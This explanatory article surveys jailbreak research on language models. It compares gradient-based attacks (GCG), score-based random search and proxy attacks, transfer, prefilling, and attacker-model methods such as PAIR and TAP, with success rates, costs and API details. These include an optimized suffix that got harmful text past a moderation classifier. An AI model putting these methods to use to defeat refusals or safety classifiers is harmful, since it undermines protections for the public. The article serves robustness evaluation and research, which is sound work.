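# How language model refusals hold up against attacks with and without access to model scores

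## What is a refusal, and what can an attacker see of it?

Large language models are programs that generate text, and the companies that offer them train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help making weapons or breaking into computers. A reply that declines such a request is a refusal. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers build jailbreaks mostly to find out how well refusals hold, and what they can build depends a good deal on what they can see of the model. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can compute how each piece of the input affects the output. An ordinary user gets a reply, or sometimes just a notice that the service has blocked the request.

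### From probabilities to a refusal

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software then picks either the most likely token (greedy decoding) or a random one according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a reply *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

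Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so people use logarithms. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* defines a token's log-probability, or logprob, as the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. A token with probability 1 has a logprob of 0, and any less likely token has a negative logprob.

Training a model to refuse means changing these probabilities. In one common step, developers pair harmful requests with written refusals and adjust the model's weights to reduce a loss, here the sum of the negative logprobs of the refusal's tokens. In another, the model writes its own replies, and developers reward the ones that human raters (or a stand-in for them) prefer. A trained model still has a small probability of complying, because neither step installs a rule against it.

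Safety training seems to change mostly the start of a model's reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the base versions, which had no safety training. Given 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock phrases, and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% of its replies with a single phrase. The chat and base models gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but differed much less on later tokens.

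The same researchers then forced the base models to begin with a refusal. Base Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions without a fixed opening, and to 2.1% when its reply had to begin with a short apology and refusal. For Gemma, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining do not usually go on to help. Conversely, when the researchers started the chat models' replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over half as they supplied more tokens. This is why so many attacks try to elicit a target opening, the compliant first words, and rely on the model to continue from there.

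Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training would stop so early in the reply: people hardly ever write examples that start to help and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal is penalized very little for what it would have written otherwise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the later tokens of a refusal follow so naturally from the earlier ones that the model learns little from them. The exact opening can vary with the request, according to *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025). The percentages call for some caution, because Llama-2 and the first Gemma are small and by now old, and many current models produce hidden reasoning before the visible reply, so the first word a user reads is no longer the first one the model generated.

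### Counting jailbreaks

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), formally defines a jailbreak. An attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, transforms it into a different prompt, and submits that prompt. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, which may be a person, a set of rules or another model, decides that the reply fulfils the original request. The judge uses the original request because the transformed prompt may look nothing like it.

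The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a reply that the judge counts as harmful. If an attack works on 33 requests out of 330, the ASR is 10%. Judges sometimes count harmless replies as harmful and sometimes miss harmful ones, so the ASR is only as accurate as the judge. It also depends on the query budget, the number of calls to the target that the attacker may make for each request, because an attack with a thousand tries has more chances to succeed than an attack with one.

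How much the attacker knows about the target also matters. A static test replays a fixed list of prompts, often ones that worked on an earlier model. An adaptive attacker designs or tunes the attack for the particular model or defence under test and revises it based on what fails. Computer security experts have long assumed an adaptive attacker who knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power.

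### Three levels of access

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, sort attackers by what they can get out of the target.

- With full access to the weights, the attacker can inspect the model's internal state and compute gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes: for each number that goes into a calculation, it gives the direction and rate at which the result changes when that number moves slightly. An attack that uses the slopes of a chosen loss to revise the input is gradient-based.
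- With queries that return scores, the attacker has no weights and no gradients but receives logits or probabilities along with each reply. Attacks that read these numbers are score-based.
- With queries that return only text, the attacker sees the finished reply and nothing of the numbers behind it. The attacks possible here are output-only.

Each level includes the access of the levels below it, since someone with the weights can also read scores and text. Papers label the levels differently. Xu and colleagues use only two labels, white-box for full access and black-box for the rest, while other authors call the middle level grey-box. Readers therefore have to check whether a "black-box" attacker saw scores.

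DeepSeek V4 Pro is a current example of full access because its developer has published the weights. The guide *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from vLLM, an open-source project for running models, explains how to serve the model on one's own machines.

Whether a model belongs at the middle level can depend on a setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", which implies that they can return scores with reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer it, so their users get only text. Where a model does return scores with reasoning off, those scores may be a poor guide to how it refuses with reasoning on.

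An attacker can also get fewer scores than the definition assumes. Nasr and colleagues assume scores for every possible token. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 reliably got the logprob of the token the model produced, but on several of the models, asking for two or more alternatives led to a server error.

Elsewhere the scores are absent. Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the logprobs request as ignored and the matching response field as always empty. Google's tutorial on logprobs uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, that they could get none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. This is one person's report and may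 describe a fault rather than a policy.

### What one query reveals

Suppose a model has only two possible first tokens, one that declines and one that complies. For prompt A, it gives the declining token a probability of 0.97 and the complying token 0.03. For prompt B, a reworded version of the same request, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The software always picks the more likely token.

| What the attacker can see | Prompt A (0.97 / 0.03) | Prompt B (0.55 / 0.45) |
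|---|---|---|
| Text only | refusal | refusal |
| Scores: logprobs of declining / complying token | −0.030 / −3.507 | −0.598 / −0.799 |
| Weights: the scores, plus the slope of the loss | −0.97 | −0.55 |

The output-only attacker learns that prompts A and B both failed, but can't tell that B came very close to working. Greedy decoding picks the complying token only when its probability passes 0.5, so any probability below that produces the same refusal.

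The score-based attacker sees that the rewording multiplied the probability of complying by fifteen, and can search by keeping changes that raise this probability and dropping those that lower it. Even the logprob of the declining token alone would help. A logprob of −0.030 corresponds to a probability of 0.97, which leaves 0.03 for everything else, although in a real vocabulary the attacker would not know how that 0.03 was divided among thousands of other tokens.

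An attacker who has the weights can estimate which changes to the prompt will help before trying them. Let the loss be the negative logprob of the complying token, which is 3.507 for prompt A, and let the gap be the complying token's logit minus the declining token's logit. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is minus the probability of declining, or −0.97, so widening the gap by a small amount lowers the loss by 0.97 times that amount. The attacker can use the chain rule to carry this slope back through the model's layers to every position in the prompt, so one query gives an estimate for every token at once. These estimates may be poor, because the slope describes small changes and the attacker can only swap one token for another.

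Random sampling lets an attacker who sees only the output estimate a token's probability, slowly, by repeating the prompt. If the software draws tokens according to their probabilities, prompt A produces the complying token about 3 times in 100, and an attacker needs 23 tries for an even chance of seeing it at least once. With prompt B, two tries give a 70% chance. Callers cannot always turn the randomness off. For example, Anthropic notes that its recent Claude models reject any temperature (the setting that controls randomness) below 1.

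None of these numbers is the probability of a harmful reply, because the judge evaluates the whole reply. A model can begin by complying and then decline, or it can comply but give a useless answer.

### The model and the system around it

The refusals described so far come from the model itself, but a company that sells access usually runs other systems alongside it, and a request can fail at several points. Xu and colleagues group defences by where they act: filters on the prompt before it reaches the model, safety instructions in the system prompt (text the operator places before the conversation), further training, interventions while the model picks tokens, and filters on the finished reply. A filter is often a safeguard classifier, a separate model that inspects prompts or replies and can block them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers for cyber and biological misuse that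 run while the model is generating and can block a reply or hold it for several seconds during review.

These failures may or may not look different to an attacker. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases. When the model declines, the caller gets ordinary text. When a classifier intervenes during generation, the response ends with a refusal marker and can name the category of policy involved, such as cyber. When the input fails a validation check, the caller gets an error code. Nasr and colleagues describe other systems that replace a blocked reply with a stock refusal, so an attacker who sees only the output cannot easily tell whether the model declined or a detector blocked the reply.

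An ASR depends on whether the attack was tested on the model alone or on the deployed system. An attack might raise the probability of the complying token from 0.03 to 0.99 and still obtain nothing, because a classifier blocks the reply. A test of the deployed system would record a failure, but the same attack would succeed for someone running the same weights without the classifier. Anyone who runs published weights can decide which filters to keep.

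### Why a failed attack proves little

The measured ASR is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, because a failed jailbreak shows only that this attack did not find a working input. In the example with 330 requests, an ASR of 10% means that at least 33 of them are breakable, provided the judge was right about those 33. Some of the other 297 might be broken by a better attack or a larger query budget. An ASR of zero is the least informative result, because a lower bound of zero holds for any model.

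Defences can be much weaker than their reported results suggest. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks raised the rate above 90% against most of them. Several of the defences target prompt injection, where the harmful instruction is hidden in a document or web page that the model reads, but the jailbreak defences did no better. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time against one that trains the model to break off harmful outputs. Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses that people find. On a subset of cases, the team's automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every case. A failed gradient-based attack is also ambiguous because of gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't usefully guide the attack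 but other attacks can still break the model.

The ASR of a given attack also depends on the test conditions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared jailbreaks against seven open models under default conditions, then replayed them after changing only the system prompt. The new prompts gave the model a personality and were unrelated to safety. For one score-based attack on Llama-2-7B, the ASR rose from 2% to 58%. In 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack, at least one personality produced a higher ASR than the default. Personalities could also lower the ASR, which fell from 54% to as low as 2% for a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B. When the harmful requests were sent without a jailbreak, the ASR was 0% under all of these system prompts, so a test with plain requests would have found no difference between them.

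## How do attacks that use gradients or scores test a refusal?

Attacks that use gradients or scores search for the prompt that most weakens the model's refusal. They usually measure progress by the probability that the reply begins with a target phrase, so their results depend on how closely that probability tracks the harmfulness of the whole reply.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known gradient-based attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, a run of tokens that need not make sense to a reader. The search tries to find the suffix with the lowest loss:

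loss(suffix) = −log P(target opening | request + suffix)

The loss is the sum of the negative logprobs of the opening's tokens. For example, if an opening has three tokens with logprobs of −0.60, −0.10 and −0.05, the loss is 0.75, and the model has a probability of *e*^−0.75, or about 0.47, of producing the whole opening.

Zou and colleagues chose a target that opens the response by agreeing and restating the request. They decided against a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers and any one text fits only one request. A single agreeable word would also be a weak target, because a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless would make that word more likely, and the model would then talk about the harmless subject.

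The search is hard because tokens come from a fixed list. Llama-2 has about 32,000 of them, which allows roughly 10^90 different suffixes of 20 tokens. Even the swaps that change only one token number 640,000, too many to test at every step. GCG uses the gradient to narrow them down. Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers called an embedding. If *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to the embedding at some position, the effect of replacing token *u* there with token *v* is roughly

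change in loss ≈ (embedding of *v* − embedding of *u*) · *g*

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. One pass forward and back through the model gives *g* for every position, and hence an estimate for all 640,000 swaps. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, still build on the same loop, which with Zou and colleagues' settings runs as follows:

1. Compute the slopes at all 20 suffix positions.
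2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest estimated fall in loss, which makes 5,120 swaps in all.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each resulting prompt to get its actual loss.
4. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss and begin again from there.

The third step is needed because the estimates are rough. *TAO-Attack* (2026) attributes this partly to the dot product, which mixes the direction of a swap with its size. Suppose one swap moves the embedding by 1 unit straight downhill, and another moves it by 5 units at 70 degrees to the downhill direction. The second gets the better estimate, 1.7 against 1, even though it moves mostly sideways. Its estimate is also less reliable because the move is larger.

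Zou and colleagues tested GCG on 100 harmful requests, using a separate suffix for each. It succeeded 99% of the time against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and 56% of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat. With the same number of evaluations, AutoPrompt, an older attack that tests swaps at only one position per step, reached 95% and 45%. Two other gradient methods managed no more than 11% on either model. Someone using only those two methods in 2023 might have concluded that both models were nearly unbreakable, even with full access to their weights.

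### The cost of a search, and a formatting slip

A full GCG run for one 20-token suffix takes 500 steps. Each step involves a gradient calculation and 512 evaluations, for a total of 256,000 evaluations. In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) reported that attacking one request took two to four hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. They estimated that 256,000 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo would have cost $18 at the prices of the time.

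Attackers can spread the computation over many requests by optimizing one suffix for all of them. Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on 25 requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it worked on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. Suffixes tailored to a single request worked only 56% of the time. Sitawarin and colleagues noted that this is odd, since a suffix that has to work for many requests should be harder to find. The most likely explanation is that the tailored searches stopped before finding suffixes that would have worked.

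A good part of Llama-2-7B's apparent resistance to the GCG attack came from a mistake in the attack, which Sitawarin and colleagues corrected in an improved version, GCG++. They counted a success when the model produced the target opening word for word. By that measure, GCG stayed at 56% however long it ran, while GCG++ reached 80% after 500 steps and 94% after 1,000. Llama-2 strongly tends to begin its replies with a space, and the original target didn't allow for one. Correcting this alone produced the largest gain, raising the rate from 56% to 76%.

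### Using another model's gradients

In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) observed that only the first half of a GCG step, making the shortlist of prompts, requires gradients and therefore weights. Picking the best prompt from the shortlist requires only the loss of each one, which an attacker can work out from returned scores. An attacker who can make the shortlist another way can therefore run the attack against a model whose weights are secret. Hayase's team and Sitawarin's both used a small open model, called a proxy, to make the shortlist.

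In PAL, an attack by Sitawarin and colleagues, the attacker computes gradients on a proxy model, Vicuna-7B, and uses them to propose 128 candidate prompts. The attacker sends only the 32 with the lowest loss on the proxy to the target, then uses the target's scores to choose which one to keep. The attacker can also retrain the proxy on the target's replies during the search to make the two models more alike.

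PAL was limited to 25,000 queries per request, about a tenth of GCG's budget. Through the OpenAI interface, reading the scores of an 18-token opening could take 36 queries per candidate, so with 32 candidates per step PAL would have reached the limit after 21 steps. It therefore stopped scoring a candidate as soon as the model's output differed from the target. People judged the replies to 50 requests. At its best, PAL succeeded on 84% of them against the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74% against the November version and 48% against Llama-2-7B. A cheaper variant, which proposed candidates at random instead of using the proxy, reached 26% on Llama-2-7B.

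Hayase and colleagues tried something harder, which was to make the model output an exact string. At each step, their attack passes 8,192 candidates through a proxy model and sends 32 to the target. The proxy was Mistral 7B, a base model, which is enough because it only has to rank candidates. It would be poorly suited to developing a transfer attack, since it has no refusals to overcome. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the attack produced 79.6% of 574 harmful strings for at most 10 cents each, and 86.0% for up to 20 cents. Part of this success came from a well-chosen starting prompt, which produced 28% of the strings before any searching. When the search started from random tokens instead, the attack produced 2 of 20 strings.

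The same search works on any system that returns a score. OpenAI's moderation service, a safeguard classifier, gave a score for each category of harmful content, and Hayase and colleagues minimized the sum of those scores without using a proxy. After 2,000 requests, they had a 20-token suffix that got 99.2% of 554 unseen harmful texts past the classifier. Without any suffix, about 34% of the texts in the full set passed.

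Both teams' attacks on OpenAI's chat and completion models relied on a setting that OpenAI changed in March 2024.

### Random search on log-probabilities

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used a random search that needs no gradients or proxies. The search starts with a 25-token suffix. At each step it changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position and checks the logprob of a chosen compliant token as the first token of the reply. It keeps the change if the logprob has risen and otherwise tries another change to the previous suffix. They allowed up to 10,000 steps and up to 10 restarts, though one run was usually enough.

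The following three-step search uses invented numbers. It starts from the earlier example, in which the complying token had a probability of 0.03 after the prompt and the declining token was the only alternative.

| Step | Logprob after the change | Probability | Best logprob so far | Decision | Text under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −3.51 | 0.03 | −3.51 | | refusal |
| 1 | −2.40 | 0.09 | −2.40 | keep | refusal |
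| 2 | −2.90 | 0.06 | −2.40 | discard | refusal |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.55 | −0.60 | keep | complying opening |

The search discarded the change at step 2 because it gave a better prompt than the starting one but a worse one than the current one. The text alone would have given no reason to keep the first change, which the third change improved on. GCG would have run 512 evaluations at each of these steps and kept the best candidate. Random search runs only one evaluation per step but needs many more steps.

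Real scores are also noisy. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, and the logprobs still varied. During a search, this noise can look like a small improvement. Hayase and colleagues measured the noise on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and found a standard deviation of 0.068 in the loss of one prompt. They decided to ignore it because their best and worst stored candidates typically differed by 3 or more. Noise of that size would not have changed any decision in the table above either.

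The 2024 attack combines the search with a hand-written template that contains the request. The team adapted the template to some of the models but used the same one for every request to a given model. The template already asks for a particular opening, which may be why one target token was enough, despite Zou and colleagues' worry about short targets. The team also used what they call self-transfer, in which the search on harder requests starts from a suffix that worked on an easy one.

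They tested 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection that Zou and colleagues had put together, and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the reply 10 out of 10. These are results from 2024, and a dash means that the team gave no figure for that combination:

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
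| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 0% | – | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 0% | – | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, adapted template | 72% | – | 100% |
| R2D2, standard template | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, adapted template | 90% | 100% | – |

For the 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2, the best earlier results were 30% and 38%, both from GCG. Those figures come from a different set of requests and a different judge, so the gap of 60 or 70 points is only approximate. Still, the gap is so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

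The Center for AI Safety trained R2D2, an open model, to withstand GCG, which succeeded against it only 6% of the time. Random search with the standard template did hardly better. A different template, which shows the model an example to imitate, succeeded 90% of the time before any search began. Random search then raised the rate to 100%, so most of the success against R2D2 came from the template. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed no search. In the same study, other methods broke Claude models, which return no scores.

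### How much the gradient helps

Random search does surprisingly well even though it ignores the information in the model's weights. Three groups have compared searches with and without gradients, and all found that gradients helped less than one might expect.

When Sitawarin and colleagues removed the gradients from GCG++ and drew the candidate swaps at random, its success rate on Llama-2-7B after 1,000 steps fell from 94% to 78%. That was still above the original GCG's 56%, but the comparison is loose because GCG++ has other improvements. Gradients helped moderately in tests by Hayase and colleagues. Their gradient-free version was about 30% more query-efficient than the original GCG, but they had also changed how the search chooses positions. With gradients, the modified search needed only about half as many queries as the original.

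*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) has the most closely matched comparison. It tested GCG and a plain random search on Llama-2-7B, with the same 20-token suffix and the same 250,000 evaluations. GCG succeeded 45% of the time and random search 42%, each with an uncertainty of four or five percentage points.

One reason may be that GCG uses the gradient only as a coarse filter. It uses the gradient to shortlist 256 tokens at each position, draws candidates from them at random, and chooses among the candidates by evaluating them. A service that returns usable scores therefore gives this kind of attacker much of what access to the weights would.

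### Newer models

Most of the models in the 2024 results are several generations old. Later results are mixed and leave out the case where an answer would be most useful.

Nurlanov and colleagues compared the attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with its own judge, taking the figures for the older attacks from earlier publications. GCG had a success rate of 43.9% on Llama-2-7B and 9.0% on the newer Llama-3-8B. The random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues had success rates of 82.0% and 95.0%. Nurlanov and colleagues' own attack, RAILS, which reads scores and uses no template, had success rates of 90.2% and 92.7%. A developer who tested only with GCG would have reported a large improvement in safety from Llama-2 to Llama-3, but the other two attacks succeeded more often on the newer model. Every model in the comparison dates from 2024 or earlier.

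Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, a more recent open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. GPT-4o judged the replies. GCG succeeded on 4.0% of AdvBench requests and 12.3% of a set of requests for harmful code. On AdvBench, it succeeded more often against two very small models, reaching 62.6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 39.9% for Llama-3.2-1B.

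Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, and suggest that this is because larger models' loss is harder to minimize. Three models are too few to establish this, though it may be right. GPT-OSS-20B is the largest of the three, but it is also the only reasoning model and the only one from OpenAI, so any of these differences could explain its low rate. The search was also small, testing 100 candidates at each of 200 steps. That is 20,000 evaluations, less than a tenth of what Zou and colleagues used. Tan and colleagues did not run a random search on GPT-OSS-20B, and given the Llama-3 results, a low GCG rate is weak evidence about how well one would have worked.

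### Does a compliant opening mean a harmful answer?

All these attacks raise the probability of an opening in the hope of getting a harmful reply. The probability of a harmful reply breaks down as follows:

P(harmful) = P(opening) × P(harmful | opening) + P(no opening) × P(harmful | no opening)

The search raises P(opening). The loss does not reward raising the probability of a harmful answer, either after the opening or without it, and a suffix can lower both. Suppose suffix X produces the opening with probability 0.90, but a harmful answer follows only 20% of the time because the suffix has muddled the request. Suffix Y produces the opening with probability 0.50, and a harmful answer follows 60% of the time. If the model never gives a harmful answer without the opening, X succeeds 18% of the time and Y 30%. The search still keeps X, because its loss is 0.11 and Y's is 0.69.

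There is still a good case for assuming that a reply's opening affects whether the rest is harmful. Qi and colleagues got harmful replies from chat models far more often when they supplied the opening themselves, and attacks that aim for a target opening would probably not have worked so often if the opening made no difference. It is unclear how loose the connection is.

Tan and colleagues measured success in two ways. One check counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the other used GPT-4o to judge whether the reply was harmful. On AdvBench, the success rate for Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3% by the phrase check and 62.6% by GPT-4o's judgment. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. For each model, about 30% of replies seem to have avoided a refusal without delivering anything harmful. This is only a rough measure of the gap between producing the target opening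 and giving a harmful answer, because a reply can lack a refusal phrase without starting with that opening, and GPT-4o can make mistakes.

They also tried a variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape dead ends. With the variant's better setting on Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6% as measured by the looser phrase check. As judged by GPT-4o, the stricter measure, it fell from 39.9% to 37.8%, a change within the margin of error.

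The phrase check did not work on GPT-OSS-20B because the model's reasoning rarely contains the stock phrases. Reasoning may also weaken the assumption that a compliant start leads to a compliant answer, because a model that reasons first has many more tokens in which to switch to a refusal. The low success rates on GPT-OSS-20B are consistent with this idea, but a search that was too short could also explain them.

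A model can also comply without producing the target opening. PAL broke the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 37 requests, but only 6 produced the target opening word for word. In the rest, the model agreed in other words or went straight to the content. The rate of exact openings and the rate of harmful replies can rank models differently. With the retrained proxy, PAL got the exact opening from Llama-2-7B for 36% of requests and from the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for 18%, but people found harmful replies for 42% of requests to Llama-2-7B and 84% to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

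The prompt with the lowest loss may not be the most effective one. Nurlanov and colleagues tested this by recording the prompts their search passed through. They took the 50 with the lowest loss and 50 from different stages of the run, then used a classifier to check which of the 100 drew harmful replies from the target model. Together with a stricter loss and several attempts per request, this raised their success rate on Llama-2-7B from 42% to about 80%. The rate was still 78% with one attempt per request, so the extra attempts explain little of the gain. But the classifier used full replies, which the plain search and GCG did not, so this attack no longer relies on scores alone. Zou and colleagues had seen a related effect when they tried suffixes on other models. Success on those models rose as the loss fell during the first half of a run, then began to drop in the second half as the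 loss levelled off.

Many of GCG's successors change the search but don't address this problem. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists variants that change the starting point, the placement of the added tokens, or how many tokens change at once. Other successors adjust the target. According to *ECHO* (2026), one adds a term that makes refusal words less likely, and another picks an opening suited to each model, but both still measure signs of compliance. ECHO instead ranks prompts by how harmful the model's complete reply is. It has to generate a whole reply for each prompt it ranks, which takes far longer than reading the probability of a few tokens. But an attacker can get a complete reply even from a service that returns no scores.

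## Which attacks work when only the text comes back?

An attacker who sees only the output text can't use logprobs to guide the search, so any guidance has to come from another source, such as another model's scores, a judge's rating of the reply, or a person reading it. Some attacks use hardly any guidance and just try many times. One needs no search because it relies on a feature of the service.

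### Transfer from another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for a working prompt on a model whose weights or scores are available, then sends it to the target. The search requires no queries to the target, and a single query may be enough to learn whether the prompt works there. The attack succeeds to the extent that the two models share weaknesses.

Andriushchenko and colleagues used transfer against Anthropic's Claude models, which returned no logprobs in 2024. They took a suffix that random search had found on GPT-4, combined it with their hand-written template, and sampled several replies from each Claude model. They also tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. GPT-4 judged the replies to the same 50 requests as before:

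| Model | Template and transferred suffix | Template and prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 100%, with judge errors |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

Transfer either worked almost every time or never. Testing Claude 3 Opus with this attack alone would have given an ASR of zero, even though prefilling broke the model on every request. Putting the template's rules in the system prompt made the transfer attack more successful, and the figures for Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Haiku come from runs that did this.

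The 100% success rate for Claude 2.1 is probably too high. Prefilling needed up to 100 attempts per request on that model. The team read the replies and found multiple harmless ones that GPT-4 had counted as harmful, a problem they saw on no other model. Even so, Claude 2.1 looked like the most robust of the six.

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) found transfer just as uneven in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. GCG suffixes that worked on Vicuna-13B also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 57% of the time, but only 4% of the time on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, and never on Llama-2-7B or two Claude models. Prompts in ordinary language, written by another model, transferred better from Vicuna to GPT-4 (27%) and Gemini Pro (25%). The researchers attribute this to weaknesses that models share because they learn from similar data, which readable prompts exploit. But the readable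 prompts worked at most 1% of the time on Llama-2 and the Claude models.

Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) sped up the search on the source model in *Refusal Before Decoding*. They trained small classifiers to predict a refusal from an open model's internal activations, the numbers its layers pass along. Ranking prompts by these predictions requires running only the model's earlier layers, which cut the time per search step by up to 72%. In several configurations, the resulting prompts transferred at least as well as those from the ordinary search. A faster search doesn't make transfer reliable, though, and Zou and colleagues found that running GCG for longer can make transfer worse.

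### An attacker model that rewrites the request

Chao and colleagues used a second language model and a judge in place of the missing score. In their attack, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attacker model writes a prompt that reframes the harmful request, for instance as role play or with an appeal to authority. The target replies and the judge rates the reply. If the reply isn't a jailbreak, the attacker model reads the prompt, reply and rating, comments on what seems to have improved, and writes another version. Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target. The prompts are in ordinary language, so PAIR exposes refusals that depend on how someone frames a request.

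PAIR ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, each up to three prompts long, for at most 90 queries per request, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. Out of 100 requests, PAIR succeeded on 88 against Vicuna-13B, 73 against Gemini Pro, 51 against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 48 against GPT-4. The successful attacks took 10 to 33 queries on average, and an attack on Vicuna cost about three cents. But PAIR succeeded on only 4 requests against Llama-2-7B, 3 against Claude Instant 1.2 and none against Claude 2.1.

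*Tree of Attacks* (2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). At each step, the attacker model writes several versions of every prompt it has kept, and the search discards the weaker ones. In the paper's tests, writing several versions raised the success rate, and discarding the weaker ones reduced the number of queries.

PAIR and TAP both need replies that differ. If the target answers every prompt with the same short refusal, the judge gives each one the lowest rating, which shows only that nothing has worked. The attacker model can keep proposing new framings, but the ratings can't guide them, and TAP has no good basis for choosing which prompts to keep.

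This could be part of the reason PAIR did so badly on Llama-2-7B, which opens nearly all its refusals with one of two stock phrases. Chao and colleagues attribute PAIR's poor results on Llama-2 and Claude to the models' extensive safety training, and both explanations may be right. Earlier HarmBench results cited by Andriushchenko and colleagues also fit the first explanation. TAP succeeded 36% of the time when it attacked GPT-4 Turbo directly, but 59% of the time when the prompts were transferred from a TAP search on another model. A source model that refuses less may have given the search more useful feedback.

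*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested these attacks on three recent Claude models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests for each attack. An attempt counted as a success only when at least four of five judge models classified the reply as harmful. One attack rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, without feedback.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
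|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP, leaving out empty replies | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Most attacks failed, but these rates still add up to hundreds of harmful replies per model. The last row matters because Fable 5 often returned nothing. Across the two attacks, it gave a non-empty reply to 56% of prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. An empty reply gives an attacker even less to read than a stock refusal. When Franco excluded empty replies, TAP broke Fable 5 about as often as Opus 4.8, though the prompts that Fable 5 answered may have been different in kind. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less exact because Franco used a newer attacker model against it.

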